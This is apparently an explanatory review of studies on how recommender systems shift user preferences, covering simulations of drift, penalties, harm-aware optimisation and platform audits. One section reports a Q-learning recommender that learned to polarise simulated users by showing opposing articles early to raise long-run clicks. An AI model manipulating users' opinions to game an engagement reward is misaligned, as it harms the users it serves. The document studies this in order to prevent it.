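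A short-sighted recommender can cause the same drift. If the user starts out liking 65% of fights instead of 30%, showing fights is already the best way to get the next like, so the recommender shows them from the first step and the user's affinity climbs to 90%. Making a recommender short-sighted removes its incentive to give up likes now to change the user, but it doesn't stop the user from changing.

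### A recommender that learned to polarise its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested this incentive on political taste. They call it "user tampering" when a recommender manipulates a user's opinions as part of a strategy to increase long-run engagement. In their causal diagram, a recommendation can affect the user's opinions, the opinions affect later clicks, and the clicks are the reward. This path is hard to remove because a recommender has to learn from clicks, which depend on opinions.

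The simulated recommender offers 30 articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There are five kinds of user, from strong left to strong right. The strong-left user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, their chance of clicking left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a limit of 75%. Right-wing users change in the mirror-image way, and centrists don't change. This rule is a simplified version of research findings that exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

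If the factor were always 1.1, seven right-wing articles would raise the strong-left user's chance of clicking a left-wing article from 40% to the 75% limit. Those seven would bring about 0.7 clicks and the next 23 articles, all left-wing, about 17, for a total of 18. Showing 30 left-wing articles instead would bring 12. The right-wing articles have to come early, because any polarisation they cause near the end leaves too few left-wing articles to make up for the lost clicks.

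The recommender learned this order using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the run testing their responses to left-wing and centrist articles. It then showed mainly right-wing articles in the second quarter and mainly left-wing ones in the second half. It did the opposite for right-wing users and showed centrists what they liked. The same phases appeared with kinds of users that were not in its training.

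A crude recommender that picked sources at random for the first ten articles, then stuck with whichever had the highest click rate, earned rewards similar to those of Q-learning. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that Q-learning repeatedly settled on polarising users when a safer strategy did about as well. But the crude recommender also shows a left-wing user about three right-wing articles in its random phase, so it gets some of the benefits of polarisation by accident. Its rewards therefore don't show how well a recommender could do without polarising anyone.

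Under the paper's formal definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if it acts differently, in at least one situation, from one trained in a world where recommendations don't change preferences. A better comparison would therefore be with a recommender trained with preference drift switched off. Running both recommenders on users whose preferences do drift would show how much extra polarisation comes from planning around the drift.

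The strategy also depends on the drift rule. These simulated users become more partisan when they see articles from the other side, so the recommender shows them those articles. Under an attraction rule, the same articles would pull them towards the centre, and the strategy would fail. In a simulation of problematic content, a planning recommender would exploit whatever rule the researcher wrote, so it is worth training it under several rules before concluding what it would do to real people.

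### Penalising departures from a safe policy

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares short-sighted and long-run recommenders and adds a penalty for shifting users' preferences. The simulated users have abstract preferences, represented as directions on a circle, and most start near 130 degrees. They tend to adopt preferences that fit the feed they expect, and they expect future feeds to resemble the current one. Users near 270 degrees choose more consistently, which makes them easier to engage. The researchers designed the simulation this way so that a planning recommender would have something to gain from shifting users' preferences.

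Carroll and colleagues judge a change in a user's preferences by asking how much the same user would have valued the chosen items with different preferences. They consider both the user's initial preferences and those the user would have developed with random recommendations. They call the changes that occur with random recommendations natural shifts and treat them as safe.

| Recommender | Value under current preferences (engagement) | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural shifts |
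|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing items that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but not as far. Carroll and colleagues stress this result because some researchers have proposed short-sightedness as a safeguard.

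The penalty is the gap between an item's value under the user's current preferences and its value under the safe ones. If c is the value under current preferences, i under initial preferences and n under natural shifts, the recommender maximises

c − w(c − i) − w(c − n).

With w = 1/3 this equals (c + i + n)/3, the equal weighting used in the experiments. The penalised long-run recommender has the highest total of the three values, as expected, because it was trained to maximise that total. Its engagement was 30% below that of the unpenalised version, a larger drop than the paper's phrase "slightly lower engagement" suggests.

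The gap can be negative, so it isn't a true distance. In the last row of the table, the chosen items are worth more under the user's initial preferences (6.21) than under the current ones (5.28), so the penalty becomes a bonus. Using the absolute value of the gap would remove the bonus.

A real platform can't observe preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of lists and choices. The model requires an assumption about how preferences produce choices, but not about how they drift. Recommenders trained on this model behaved much like those trained on the simulated users, and the model correctly ranked the penalised version above the unpenalised one. But for the unpenalised long-run recommender, the worst case, it estimated a value of 1.28 under initial preferences, when the true figure was −0.08. The histories came largely from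 random or nearly random recommendations, so they contained few sequences like those a long-run recommender produces.

None of these experiments includes problematic content. If a user initially had a strong taste for violent clips and comedy recommendations gradually replaced it, the penalty would count this as a departure from safety, just as it would count a comedy fan's drift towards violence. Random recommendations don't solve the problem, since under some drift rules they also push users to extremes. To treat the two changes in taste differently, the objective needs harm labels for the items as well as a record of the user's earlier preferences.

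## Testing ways to stop the drift

The penalty that Carroll and colleagues tested changes the recommender's objective. Kalimeris and colleagues simulated two simpler interventions. One removes problematic items from the catalogue, and the other updates the user vector more slowly.

### Removing items

In the prevalence runs, cutting problematic items from 1% to 0.1% of the mixture catalogue delayed the rise in their share of recommendations for users who already like them, but did not stop it. For a user who starts at 0.15 on every feature, with β = 1 and γ = 0.5, the model's equations imply that problematic items fill half the feed after about 16 steps at a prevalence of 1% and after about 34 steps at 0.1%, a delay of about 18 steps.

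Removal also makes the user's preferences grow slightly faster. After 16 steps, the user's value on each feature is about 0.37 at the lower prevalence and 0.32 at the higher one. Problematic items score so high for this user that the drift function is almost zero for them, so the ordinary items that replace them strengthen preferences more. This result follows from the shape of an invented function, so it isn't a reason for a platform to leave the items up. But it shows that an intervention can improve the feed while the user's taste gets worse.

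### Updating the user vector more slowly

The second intervention changes one user's feed but not the catalogue. Kalimeris and colleagues compared four schedules for adjusting the learning rate every 20 steps. In the table, n is the number of 20-step periods completed.

| Schedule | Learning rate | Sum of rates over 200 steps | Steps needed for a sum of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 200 | 200 |
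| Fast decay | 1/(1 + n) | 59 | about 250,000 |
| Slow decay | 1/(1 + √n) | 80 | about 900 |
| Per feature | 1 / (user's value on that feature) | varies | varies |

They report that slower updates weakened the growth in preferences and kept recommendations more varied. Judging by the sums in the table, this is probably because a lower rate takes the user along nearly the same path in more steps. After 200 steps of fast decay, the user is roughly where a constant rate would have taken them in 59. Fast decay nearly freezes the user vector, while slow decay only delays the drift.

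A platform would also have to slow the updates before the feed narrows. In the removal example, half of the user's feed is problematic by about step 16, but neither decaying schedule lowers its rate until step 20.

The per-feature schedule, as printed, gives a rate above 1 whenever the user's value is below 1. At a value of 0.15, the rate is 6.7, and the same user would reach a half-problematic feed in about two steps. The schedule would also push negative values in the wrong direction. Anyone reusing it should take the absolute value and cap the rate at 1.

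A recommender that updates slowly learns less about the user, including what they dislike. In the three-clip example with β = 2, skipping the street fight lowers its chance of appearing from 16% to about 7% at a learning rate of 1. At a rate of 0.1, which fast decay reaches after 180 steps, the chance falls only to 15%, so a user who no longer likes violent clips would keep getting them.

The simulation probably also overstates the benefit of slower updating, because the user's true taste depends on the recommender's estimate, so slowing the estimate also slows the change in taste. If the user has a separate taste, as in the modified one-feature example, it still rises from 0.30 to 0.93 in four steps at any learning rate. Slower updating would then protect the user only to the extent that a more varied feed does.

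A more varied feed may help in some models. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2024) analysed a recommender that wrongly treats users' tastes as fixed. They found that algorithms that rely more on the data they already have can polarise preferences.

### Filtering what users report

Platforms could also use direct complaints. In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) studied a month of data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, on 7,601 users who had reported at least one video or asked the platform not to recommend it. About 8% of them were later shown a video they had objected to. Complaints were rare even among these users, 60% of whom objected to fewer than one video in 1,000. Reported videos had about the same watch-time pattern as others, so a simulation that infers dislike from short viewing would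 miss many of them.

De Toni and colleagues propose a filter that keeps the expected share of unwanted items within a guaranteed limit. The platform tests different thresholds on held-out data and picks one that meets the limit with a small safety margin. With 1,000 held-out cases and a limit of 2%, the measured share must be about 1.9% or less. The filter fills the gaps in the list with harmless videos the user has already watched.

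The guarantee requires future cases to resemble the held-out ones. A feedback loop can break that condition, because the filter changes what people see and their tastes may change in response. A simulation of this filter with drifting users should measure the share of unwanted content in every round and test whether choosing a new threshold at each retraining brings that share back within the limit.

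### When showing the most clickable items minimises harm

Chee and colleagues assume that the filter removes every harmful item from the recommendations, so users can find these items only on their own. At each step, the user either clicks on a recommendation or makes an organic choice from all items, including the harmful ones.

An item's weight is e to the power of its score for the user. If the recommended items have a total weight of s, the chance of a click is s/(s + c), where a larger c means that the user ignores recommendations more often. Organic choices are proportional to weight. If q is the harmful share of organic choices, then

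harm = (1 − click rate) × q.

The recommender's objective is the click rate minus λ times harm, where λ is the penalty. Substituting the formula for harm gives

objective = (1 + λq) × click rate − λq.

With fixed tastes, recommendations cannot change q. The objective then rises with the click rate whatever the value of λ, so recommending the most clickable items is best even for a platform that cares only about reducing harm. If 20% of organic choices are harmful, raising the click rate from 60% to 80% halves harm from 8% to 4%. Adding even a large harm penalty to the objective could therefore leave the recommendations unchanged.

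This result depends on the filter being perfect. If borderline items can appear in the feed, a click can be harmful, and the list most likely to get clicks may be the most harmful.

### Why the result fails once tastes move

Chee and colleagues then let users' tastes change through attraction with anchoring. Recommendations now affect q, because what users watch changes what they look for later.

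Suppose a platform can recommend a stunt video, at +1 on the violence scale, or a gardening video, at −1. A street fight video, also at +1, is available only on other sites. The user starts at 0.1, and c is 1. The rates come from Chee and colleagues' main experiment: 0.5 for the pull of a harmless item, 0.25 for a harmful one and 0.15 for the user's original taste.

| Recommendation | Taste | Click rate | Harm |
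|---|---|---|---|
| Stunt, fixed taste | 0.10 | 52% | 17% |
| Gardening, fixed taste | 0.10 | 48% | 19% |
| Stunt, after taste settles | 0.72 | 67% | 15% |
| Gardening, after taste settles | −0.57 | 64% | 7% |

With a fixed taste, the stunt video is better than the gardening video on both measures. Once the taste has settled, the stunt video still gets slightly more clicks but causes twice as much harm. The gardening video then has the higher objective value whenever λ is above about 0.45.

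The settled values are the anchored user's fixed points, which Chee and colleagues call stationary tastes. With a for the anchoring weight, r for an item's pull and p for the chance of choosing it,

stationary taste = (a × original taste + sum of r × p × item) / (a + sum of r × p).

The probabilities on the right side of the equation depend on the taste on the left, so Chee and colleagues cannot solve for taste directly. They start with a guess, calculate the right side, put the result back in and repeat. In their experiments, the result always settled within ten rounds, even when their proof did not guarantee it.

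#### Alternating optimisation

An obvious way to find good recommendations is to alternate between finding the best recommendations for the current taste and finding the stationary taste that those recommendations produce. In the example, the first step picks the stunt video at a taste of 0.1. The second step moves the taste to 0.72, where the stunt video is still the most clickable, so the procedure stops.

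The penalty never had any influence, because alternating optimisation holds the taste fixed each time it looks for the best recommendations, and with a fixed taste those recommendations don't depend on λ. At λ = 100, the stunt video has an objective value of −13.9 and the gardening video −6.4. The gap grows in proportion to λ, so alternating optimisation can be worse than the best policy by any amount.

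Chee and colleagues prove this with a three-item example. One harmless item points almost the same way as the harmful one, the other harmless item points away from it, and the first has a very slightly higher starting score. The example can't meet their condition for a unique stationary taste, although they say it can, because the condition would require every item vector to be shorter than about 0.09 and all three are longer than 1. The conclusion still holds, since the stunt example has a single stationary taste for each recommendation and fails in the same way.

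#### The gradient method

The method that works accounts for two ways a small change in the recommendations would affect the objective. The change immediately affects clicks and harm at the user's current taste, and it also shifts the stationary taste.

The second effect is harder to calculate because it feeds back on itself. Suppose that recommending gardening a little more often would shift the user's taste by 0.010 if their chances of choosing each item stayed the same. The new taste changes those chances, which shifts the taste again. If each shift causes another that is 0.15 times as large, the total shift is 0.010/(1 − 0.15), or about 0.012. With many features, a matrix inverse replaces the division.

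A standard optimiser then improves the policy step by step. It may stop at a policy that is only locally best, so Chee and colleagues ran it from nine starting points and kept the best result.

### Results on five film genres

The experiment used the IMDb-labelled film data described earlier, with 100 films and 100 users per genre. The recommender showed one film at a time, and λ was 100. The table gives the average click rate and harm once tastes had settled.

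| Genre | Gradient: clicks, harm | Alternating: clicks, harm | Random: clicks, harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.810, 0.055 | 0.774, 0.070 | 0.487, 0.162 |
| Adventure | 0.676, 0.041 | 0.666, 0.045 | 0.303, 0.095 |
| Comedy | 0.717, 0.045 | 0.684, 0.054 | 0.306, 0.116 |
| Fantasy | 0.649, 0.034 | 0.662, 0.034 | 0.223, 0.082 |
| Science fiction | 0.812, 0.037 | 0.742, 0.055 | 0.385, 0.129 |

In science fiction, the gradient method cut harm by a third compared with alternating optimisation and got more clicks. In fantasy, the two methods were nearly equal and the gradient method got slightly fewer clicks, although the paper says it did better on both measures in every genre. The improvement of up to 77% that Chee and colleagues highlight is the gain in the objective over random recommendation in science fiction. The gain over alternating optimisation in that genre was 39%.

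Alternating optimisation, which accounts for drift, did slightly worse in science fiction than a policy that ignored drift and recommended the best film for the user's original taste. That policy had a click rate of 0.749 and harm of 0.054.

The gradient method reduces harm mainly by raising the click rate, so that users look for films on their own less often. When they do, they are almost as likely to pick a harmful film as with the other methods. This probability, q, can be estimated by dividing average harm by the average share of choices that are organic. In science fiction, q was about 20% with the gradient method and 21% with both alternating and random recommendations, and the differences in other genres were similarly small. The higher click rate accounted for more than four-fifths of the improvement over alternating optimisation in science fiction.

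So the method mostly moves users towards films that they will keep clicking on, and only slightly away from harmful ones. This may explain why the gradient policy did well on harm even when λ was zero, a result that Chee and colleagues call counterintuitive. Most of the reduction in harm already comes from maximising long-run clicks.

The benefit depends on the assumption that a click on a recommendation replaces a choice the user would have made elsewhere. If people watch the recommended film and then look for the harmful one anyway, most of the reduction disappears. A simulation could test this by giving users a fixed number of organic choices per day, however often they click on recommendations.

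The results also depend on the simulation's settings. Chee and colleagues chose a different c for each genre, between 3 and 13, to make harm as common as possible while alternating optimisation still got clicks more than half the time, so the genres are not directly comparable. The gradient method's advantage over alternating optimisation shrank as users became more strongly anchored. It also shrank as harmful films pulled harder on users' tastes, and eventually disappeared. Chee and colleagues leave other drift rules, such as biased assimilation, to future work.

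### When the content comes back

A platform may impose a penalty after an incident and relax it once things look normal. Hiremath (2026), in *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization*, tests whether the harmful content then returns. In the test, a piece of content spreads for 500 steps, disappears for 200, and reappears for another 500 under the same visible conditions. The recommender's settings stay frozen throughout, and its memory is wiped before the content reappears.

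Hiremath proves that if the platform responds only to what is currently visible, the second outbreak has the same probabilities as the first. This includes platforms whose temporary penalty has decayed to zero. The proof is short because the assumptions rule out any difference between the two phases.

The proposed remedy has the platform keep a lasting record of harm in each region of the network. Each region has a trace, which rises with harm and fades by 10% per step, and a scar, which grows while the trace is above a threshold and never fades. The platform sends less content into scarred regions. If harmful regions have a scar 1 unit larger than the others, the odds of the next step going there fall by a factor of e², or about 7, so a 20% chance becomes roughly 3%.

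| Platform, 250-node network | Second peak relative to first | Reward in the last phase |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender sees the harm history, routing unchanged | 0.98 | 96% |
| Blocks risky actions | 0.78 | 82% |
| Scars change the routing | 0.33 | 82% |
| Scars switched off when the content returns | 0.91 | 82% |

The last row shows that the suppression lasts only as long as the restriction, because nothing else in the system had changed to prevent a second outbreak.

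A permanent scar also keeps a region suppressed if the platform chose that region by mistake, so Hiremath tried scars that fade slowly and got a ratio of 0.38. But the suggested range of fading rates is wide. A scar that keeps 99.9% of its size per step retains 82% after the 200-step gap, while one that keeps 95% retains almost nothing.

These experiments simulate content spreading through a network of users whose tastes don't drift. If their tastes did drift, the outcome would also depend on how their affinity changed during the restriction. In a recommender that learns from clicks, content may also return quickly because the platform collects no new reactions to fight clips while it hides them. When the restriction ends, it may still have its old, high estimate of the user's interest.

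Interventions can also change what the recommender learns about users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which a short-video platform boosted clips of celebrities telling people to go to sleep. The clips ran between 1 and 5 a.m. for a week. Late-night use rose by 14.75%, and some of the increase in engagement lasted for weeks after the campaign. Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign revealed an interest in celebrity videos that the recommender had underestimated, and that the recommender then served more of them. A simulation that ends with the intervention, or that switches off retraining, would miss this effect.

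### Testing an intervention under several user rules

Suppose a platform responds to a run of 20 street-fight clips by showing 20 comedy clips, then shows 20 more fights. The table shows the results for the user who starts at 0.2, using the earlier drift rules and rates. For boredom, it gives the user's response to fights, since the underlying taste doesn't change.

| Rule | After 20 fights | After 20 comedies | After 20 more fights |
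|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed taste | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Attraction | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Attraction with anchoring | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| Biased assimilation | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Self-reinforcement | 1.35 | 1.35 | 9.05 |
| Boredom | −0.06 | 0.17 | −0.07 |

Under three of the rules, the pause reverses the drift but gives no protection afterwards. Under self-reinforcement, it only halts the drift until the pause ends. Under boredom, it makes the user more receptive to fights. A researcher who tested the pause only with anchored users would have recommended it without finding any of this.

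Adding variety to the feed has the same weakness. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* simulated 100 users over 30 steps, repeated 200 times, and found that occasionally recommending content that differed from the user's opinion reduced polarisation, with some loss of engagement. Its users' opinions move towards the content they see, but those in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation become more partisan when they see the other side, so the same variety would polarise them.

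A reasonable procedure for testing an intervention would go as follows.

1. Choose rules that disagree about what exposure does. A minimum set is fixed taste, attraction with anchoring, self-reinforcement and boredom. It is also worth including people who manage their own exposure, like the "reactive users" described by Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to keep their preferences from changing.

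2. Match the speed of the rules where possible. At a rate of 0.1, attraction takes the user from 0.2 to 0.72 in ten fights and self-reinforcement takes them to 0.52. Lowering the attraction rate to 0.05 brings both to 0.52. Otherwise, an intervention may seem to work better under one rule only because drift under that rule is slower.

3. Tune the intervention under one rule, freeze its settings and test it under the others. Carroll and colleagues did something similar with a user model learned from data. A penalised recommender trained only on that model scored 15.52 on their combined measure when they tested it on the original simulated users, against 16.05 for one trained on those users directly. The unpenalised version trained on the learned model scored 3.36. Their learned model came from data on the same kind of user, so a test across different drift rules would be harder to pass.

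4. Run each case with and without the intervention, using the same starting users and matched random draws. Measure affinity for a fixed set of problematic items as well as exposure and engagement, and measure how well the recommender serves harmless tastes. Let the loop run well past the point where the optimiser reports success. Mariano and Frasca give examples in which an optimal policy exists but opinions still grow without limit.

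5. Withdraw the intervention and keep both the users and the retraining going for at least as long as the intervention lasted. Then bring the problematic content back, if the intervention had removed it.

6. Judge the intervention by its worst plausible case, and be careful about which case that is. *On personal recommendations in social networks* (2026) designs recommendations that steer people towards a chosen opinion without knowing exactly how receptive they are. Its robust version assumes the least receptive person in the range, because everyone else will be easier to persuade. For an intervention against drift, the cautious assumption is the opposite one, that the user is as easily influenced as the evidence allows. If two interventions swap places when the rule changes, the choice between them has to wait for evidence about which rule real users follow.

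## Checking the simulation against real platforms

A simulation of preference amplification predicts that the feed will contain more problematic content and that the user will watch more of it. It also predicts that the user's taste will change, so that they pick more problematic items even from an unchanged list. A model in which users' tastes are fixed can also predict rising exposure and consumption, so evidence of those two effects can't show whether real users' tastes drift or, if they do, which drift rule they follow.

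| Evidence | Exposure | Consumption | Change in taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit with scripted accounts | Yes | No | No |
| Browsing records of real people | Usually not | Yes | Only indirectly |
| Bots trained on real viewing histories | Yes | Partly | No |
| Experiment that changes real feeds | Yes | Yes | Only with a later test on the same items for everyone |
| Experiment with surveys before and after | Set by the researcher | Yes | Opinions, but not taste for content |

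### A trial on Facebook

Kalimeris and colleagues tested an intervention on Facebook's video recommender. They identified users whose viewing averaged more than 25% borderline nudity over a week, according to a classifier. These videos were mild and broke no rules. For users in the treatment group, the recommender multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. The trial lasted three weeks, with 37,000 users in each group.

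Both groups saw about the same amount of borderline content at the start. The treatment group then saw progressively less than the control group, and its overall interactions, such as likes and comments, rose by up to 2%.

Exposure fell partly because lowering a video's score directly makes the recommender show it less. In the three-clip example at β = 2, multiplying the street fight's score by 0.1 cuts its chance of appearing from 16% to 9% before the user has reacted to anything. The gap between the groups also widened over time, which a single cut in scores doesn't fully explain. The recommender may have lowered its estimates as it collected fewer likes for borderline videos, users may have lost interest, or people who rarely open the app may have been affected later. The trial didn't measure users' tastes, so we can't tell which of these explanations is right.

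The rise in interactions supports the intervention more than it supports the drift model. In that model, people generally like high-scoring items more, so demoting videos that filled a user's feed should reduce likes somewhat, at least at first. Interactions may have risen because these users had seen too much borderline content, as the boredom rule would predict. Another possibility is that people watch near-nudity without wanting to like it or comment on it publicly, in which case almost any replacement would get more visible reactions.

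Copying this treatment's multiplication directly into a simulation can promote an item instead of demoting it, because inner-product scores can be negative and multiplying a negative score by 0.1 raises it. Multiplying the item's softmax weight by a number between 0 and 1 always demotes it.

### Scripted accounts on TikTok

In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 automated accounts for up to 16 days and recorded more than 80,000 videos. They assigned most accounts a topic (flat-earth claims, vaccination, climate change or US politics) and a side. Cooking was the neutral comparison.

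Each account first searched for its topic and watched 25 matching videos. It then scrolled through TikTok's main feed for about an hour a day. The language model GPT-4.1 was used to determine from each video's description and transcript whether the video matched the account's interests. The account watched matching videos to the end, liked and bookmarked them, and skipped the rest after a second or two.

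One group of 32 accounts started with both cooking and a polarising topic. The two interests soon made up around 70% of their feeds, but nearly all of that was cooking. Another 32 accounts started with only the polarising topic, but also liked any cooking video they saw.

| Starting topic | Videos on the topic, eight accounts over 15 days | What happened to the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | Cooking took over |
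| Vaccination | 126 | Cooking took over towards the end |
| Flat earth | 735 | Cooking led after five days |
| US politics | 5,117 | Politics stayed at about 60% to 80% |

Pecher and colleagues see signs that TikTok suppresses topics prone to misinformation. They argue that popularity alone can't explain this, because vaccine and political hashtags are similarly popular. But hashtag counts don't show how many suitable videos TikTok had available to recommend, and the accounts' strong interest in cooking gave the recommender an easy alternative. Accounts with no second interest would be a better test of suppression.

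The results still suggest that TikTok treats different kinds of misinformation differently. Accounts that began with anti-vaccine videos got an average of only two vaccine videos over the 15 days, while accounts that began with flat-earth videos kept getting more of them. A simulation that gives all problematic items the same label and scores them by the same rule could not reproduce this difference.

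The political feeds also provide a rough check on how far a simulated feed should narrow. They narrowed within about a day and then levelled off, with 10% to 20% of videos usually still outside the account's interests. If a simulated feed becomes 99% problematic, its recommender probably explores less than TikTok's did.

None of these changes came from preference drift, because GPT-4.1 had the same instructions on the last day as on the first. An account assigned to like left-wing videos would still have liked them after two weeks of right-wing ones. Pecher and colleagues use "personalisation drift" to mean a change in the feed. Their accounts are a real-world version of the fixed-taste simulation, in which exposure rises because the recommender learns. A researcher could test the simulated user against a real recommender by adding a drift rule to such an account, but the rule would still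 be invented.

Another audit suggests that searching has little lasting effect on the feed if the account doesn't also watch and like what it finds. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, gave accounts in France, Italy and Sweden a stated age of 13, 16, 19 or 40. Each account scrolled, searched for terms related to harmful content, and scrolled again. Between 35% and 56% of search results were harmful, compared with 9% to 44% of the feed just before the search. After the search, the harmful share of the feed returned to its earlier level. The accounts moved to the next video after a second or less, so they gave the recommender little sign of interest. The language model that labeled the videos agreed only moderately with native speakers (Cohen's kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), so the labels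 are also noisy.

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that audit results are hard to reproduce and remain valid only for a short time. For example, Pecher and colleagues cite audits from around the 2024 US election that found a tilt towards right-wing content. In January 2026, their own four accounts, which were equally interested in left-wing and right-wing content, got mostly left-wing political videos. Anyone who tunes a simulation to match an audit should therefore record the date of the audit.

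### Records of real viewing

Browsing records show what real people watched, including videos they reached through search, subscriptions or other websites. If recommendations commonly made people want more extreme material, their consumption of it should grow over months of use. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite panel studies in which people's viewing of radical content on YouTube did not, on average, increase over time or with longer sessions. Their viewing was strongly related to what they read elsewhere on the web.

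This is evidence against strong drift in most users, but an average could hide a small group whose tastes changed a lot. Growth in an individual's viewing would not prove drift either. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews an earlier study of nearly six million YouTube commenters, in which people who commented on moderately extreme channels were more likely to comment on more extreme ones later. Recommendations could have changed their tastes, but so could friends, news events or other websites.

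Hosseinmardi and colleagues used "counterfactual bots" to compare what people went on to watch with what the recommender would have supplied. They drew 125 viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos. The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan content than the people did, whether they took the top sidebar recommendation or picked at random from the sidebar or homepage. The difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos.

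The study treats this difference as the user's own preference. But if years of recommendations had already made someone more extreme, the method would count the effect on their later choices as preference too. The result is evidence that YouTube's recommender wasn't pushing these users further at the time, but it doesn't show whether earlier recommendations had shaped their tastes.

In a second experiment, bots watched a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a moderate viewer's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 moderate videos, however long the earlier history was. On the homepage, a few remained after 90, and a longer far-right history slowed the decline. A researcher can test a simulated recommender the same way by having a simulated user watch 30 or 120 fight clips and then only comedy, and counting the steps until fights leave the feed. The exact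 figures apply only to YouTube on desktop computers after its 2019 changes to recommendations, and the bots watched months' worth of videos in two or three days.

These findings fit the taste-driven simulation by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, in which users watched less extreme content, on average, than they would have without a recommender. The bot experiments don't test whether the preferences of the people in the panel had drifted.

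### Experiments on opinions and sharing

Liu and colleagues built a video site that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube recommendations. Across four studies, they recruited 8,883 people to watch videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three studies, each person watched an opening video and then chose up to four more, each from a list of four recommendations. One version of the site was slanted, with three recommendations on the same side as the last video and one on the other side. Another was balanced, with two from each side. Participants answered questions about the issue a week before watching and again right after.

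The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their opinions. Compared with balanced recommendations, they led liberals to choose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often and conservatives to choose them 12 points less often. Most effects on opinion were too small to distinguish from zero. In the third study, conservatives moved 0.03 to the right on an opinion scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who started with a conservative video moved 0.05 to the right. In the fourth study, participants watched fixed sequences, and making the videos more extreme as the session went on had no detectable effect.

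The experiment could still have missed a drift rate that matters in the long run. Over four choices, a difference of 6 to 12 percentage points means that people swapped, on average, only a quarter to half of one video each. Under the attraction rule, with opposing videos at 0 and 1, swapping one video changes a person's opinion by about r, the drift rate.

| Drift rate per video | Expected effect of slanted recommendations | Gap closed by 100 videos from one side |
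|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.05 | Almost 100% |
| 0.01 | Less than 0.005 | 63% |
| 0.001 | Less than 0.0005 | 10% |

The first three studies could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. Their results therefore make a rate well above 0.1 unlikely for these two issues, but they couldn't have detected a rate of 0.01, which would matter to someone who watches 100 videos a week. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out long-term effects or effects on a small, vulnerable group. They also avoided subjects such as white nationalism and vaccine scepticism for ethical reasons.

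Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, studied a much longer change to a real platform, an Indian app similar to TikTok. From February to December 2023, the app replaced personalised feeds with random posts for two million users, while six million others kept the usual recommender. Kalra analysed about 232,000 active Hindi-speaking users, focusing on hostility towards Muslims, and counted posts as toxic if a classifier rated them abusive or disrespectful. Over a month, users with random feeds saw 27% fewer toxic posts and spent 35% less time on the app.

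With the random feed, users who had previously seen the most toxic posts saw 49% fewer, while those who had seen the fewest saw about 13 a month instead of 10. The users who saw more toxic posts didn't share more of them, and across all treated users, the chance of sharing a toxic post after seeing it rose by 18%. If exposure created a taste for these posts through attraction, users who saw fewer should have become less willing to share them, and users who saw more should have become more willing.

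Kalra interprets this as evidence that users have largely fixed preferences. It is evidence against fast attraction, but the sharing rate is an imperfect measure of taste. Treated users went looking for posts the feed no longer showed them, and people are probably more likely to share something they searched for. The heavy viewers may also have been less tired of toxic posts once they saw fewer. A later survey found no detectable difference in political attitudes between the groups, and it was precise enough to rule out a gap of about 5 percentage points.

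In a 2023 experiment on X, researchers randomly assigned nearly 5,000 Americans to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Switching to the algorithmic feed moved some political opinions to the right, while switching away from it had no comparable effect. Bocconi University puts the shift at about 0.1 standard deviations and reports that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists.

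Those follows could keep bringing conservative posts into the feed after the algorithm was switched off. Researchers who simulate recommendations as the only source of content would miss this effect or mistake it for a permanent change in taste. Adding a list of followed accounts to the simulation would let them test how much of the persistence comes from follows and how much from changes in taste.

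### Selection and influence in eating-disorder content

It is hard to tell whether vulnerable people seek out eating-disorder content or become more vulnerable by seeing it. In October 2025, Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* described an internal Meta study. The "eating disorder adjacent" content included posts that prominently displayed or judged people's bodies and posts about disordered eating.

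Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–2024 school year and then examined what they saw on Instagram over three months, according to the Deccan Chronicle. For the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using the app, this content made up 10.5% of what they saw, compared with 3.3% for the others. A wider group of sensitive content, including risky behaviour and suffering, made up 27%, compared with 13.6%.

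These figures could reflect selection, in which a teenager who already dislikes their body searches for diet videos or lingers over pictures of thin people, and the recommender then shows them more. The figures could also reflect influence, in which the posts make the teenager feel worse. Both could happen at once, and Meta's researchers said they could not establish the direction of cause and effect.

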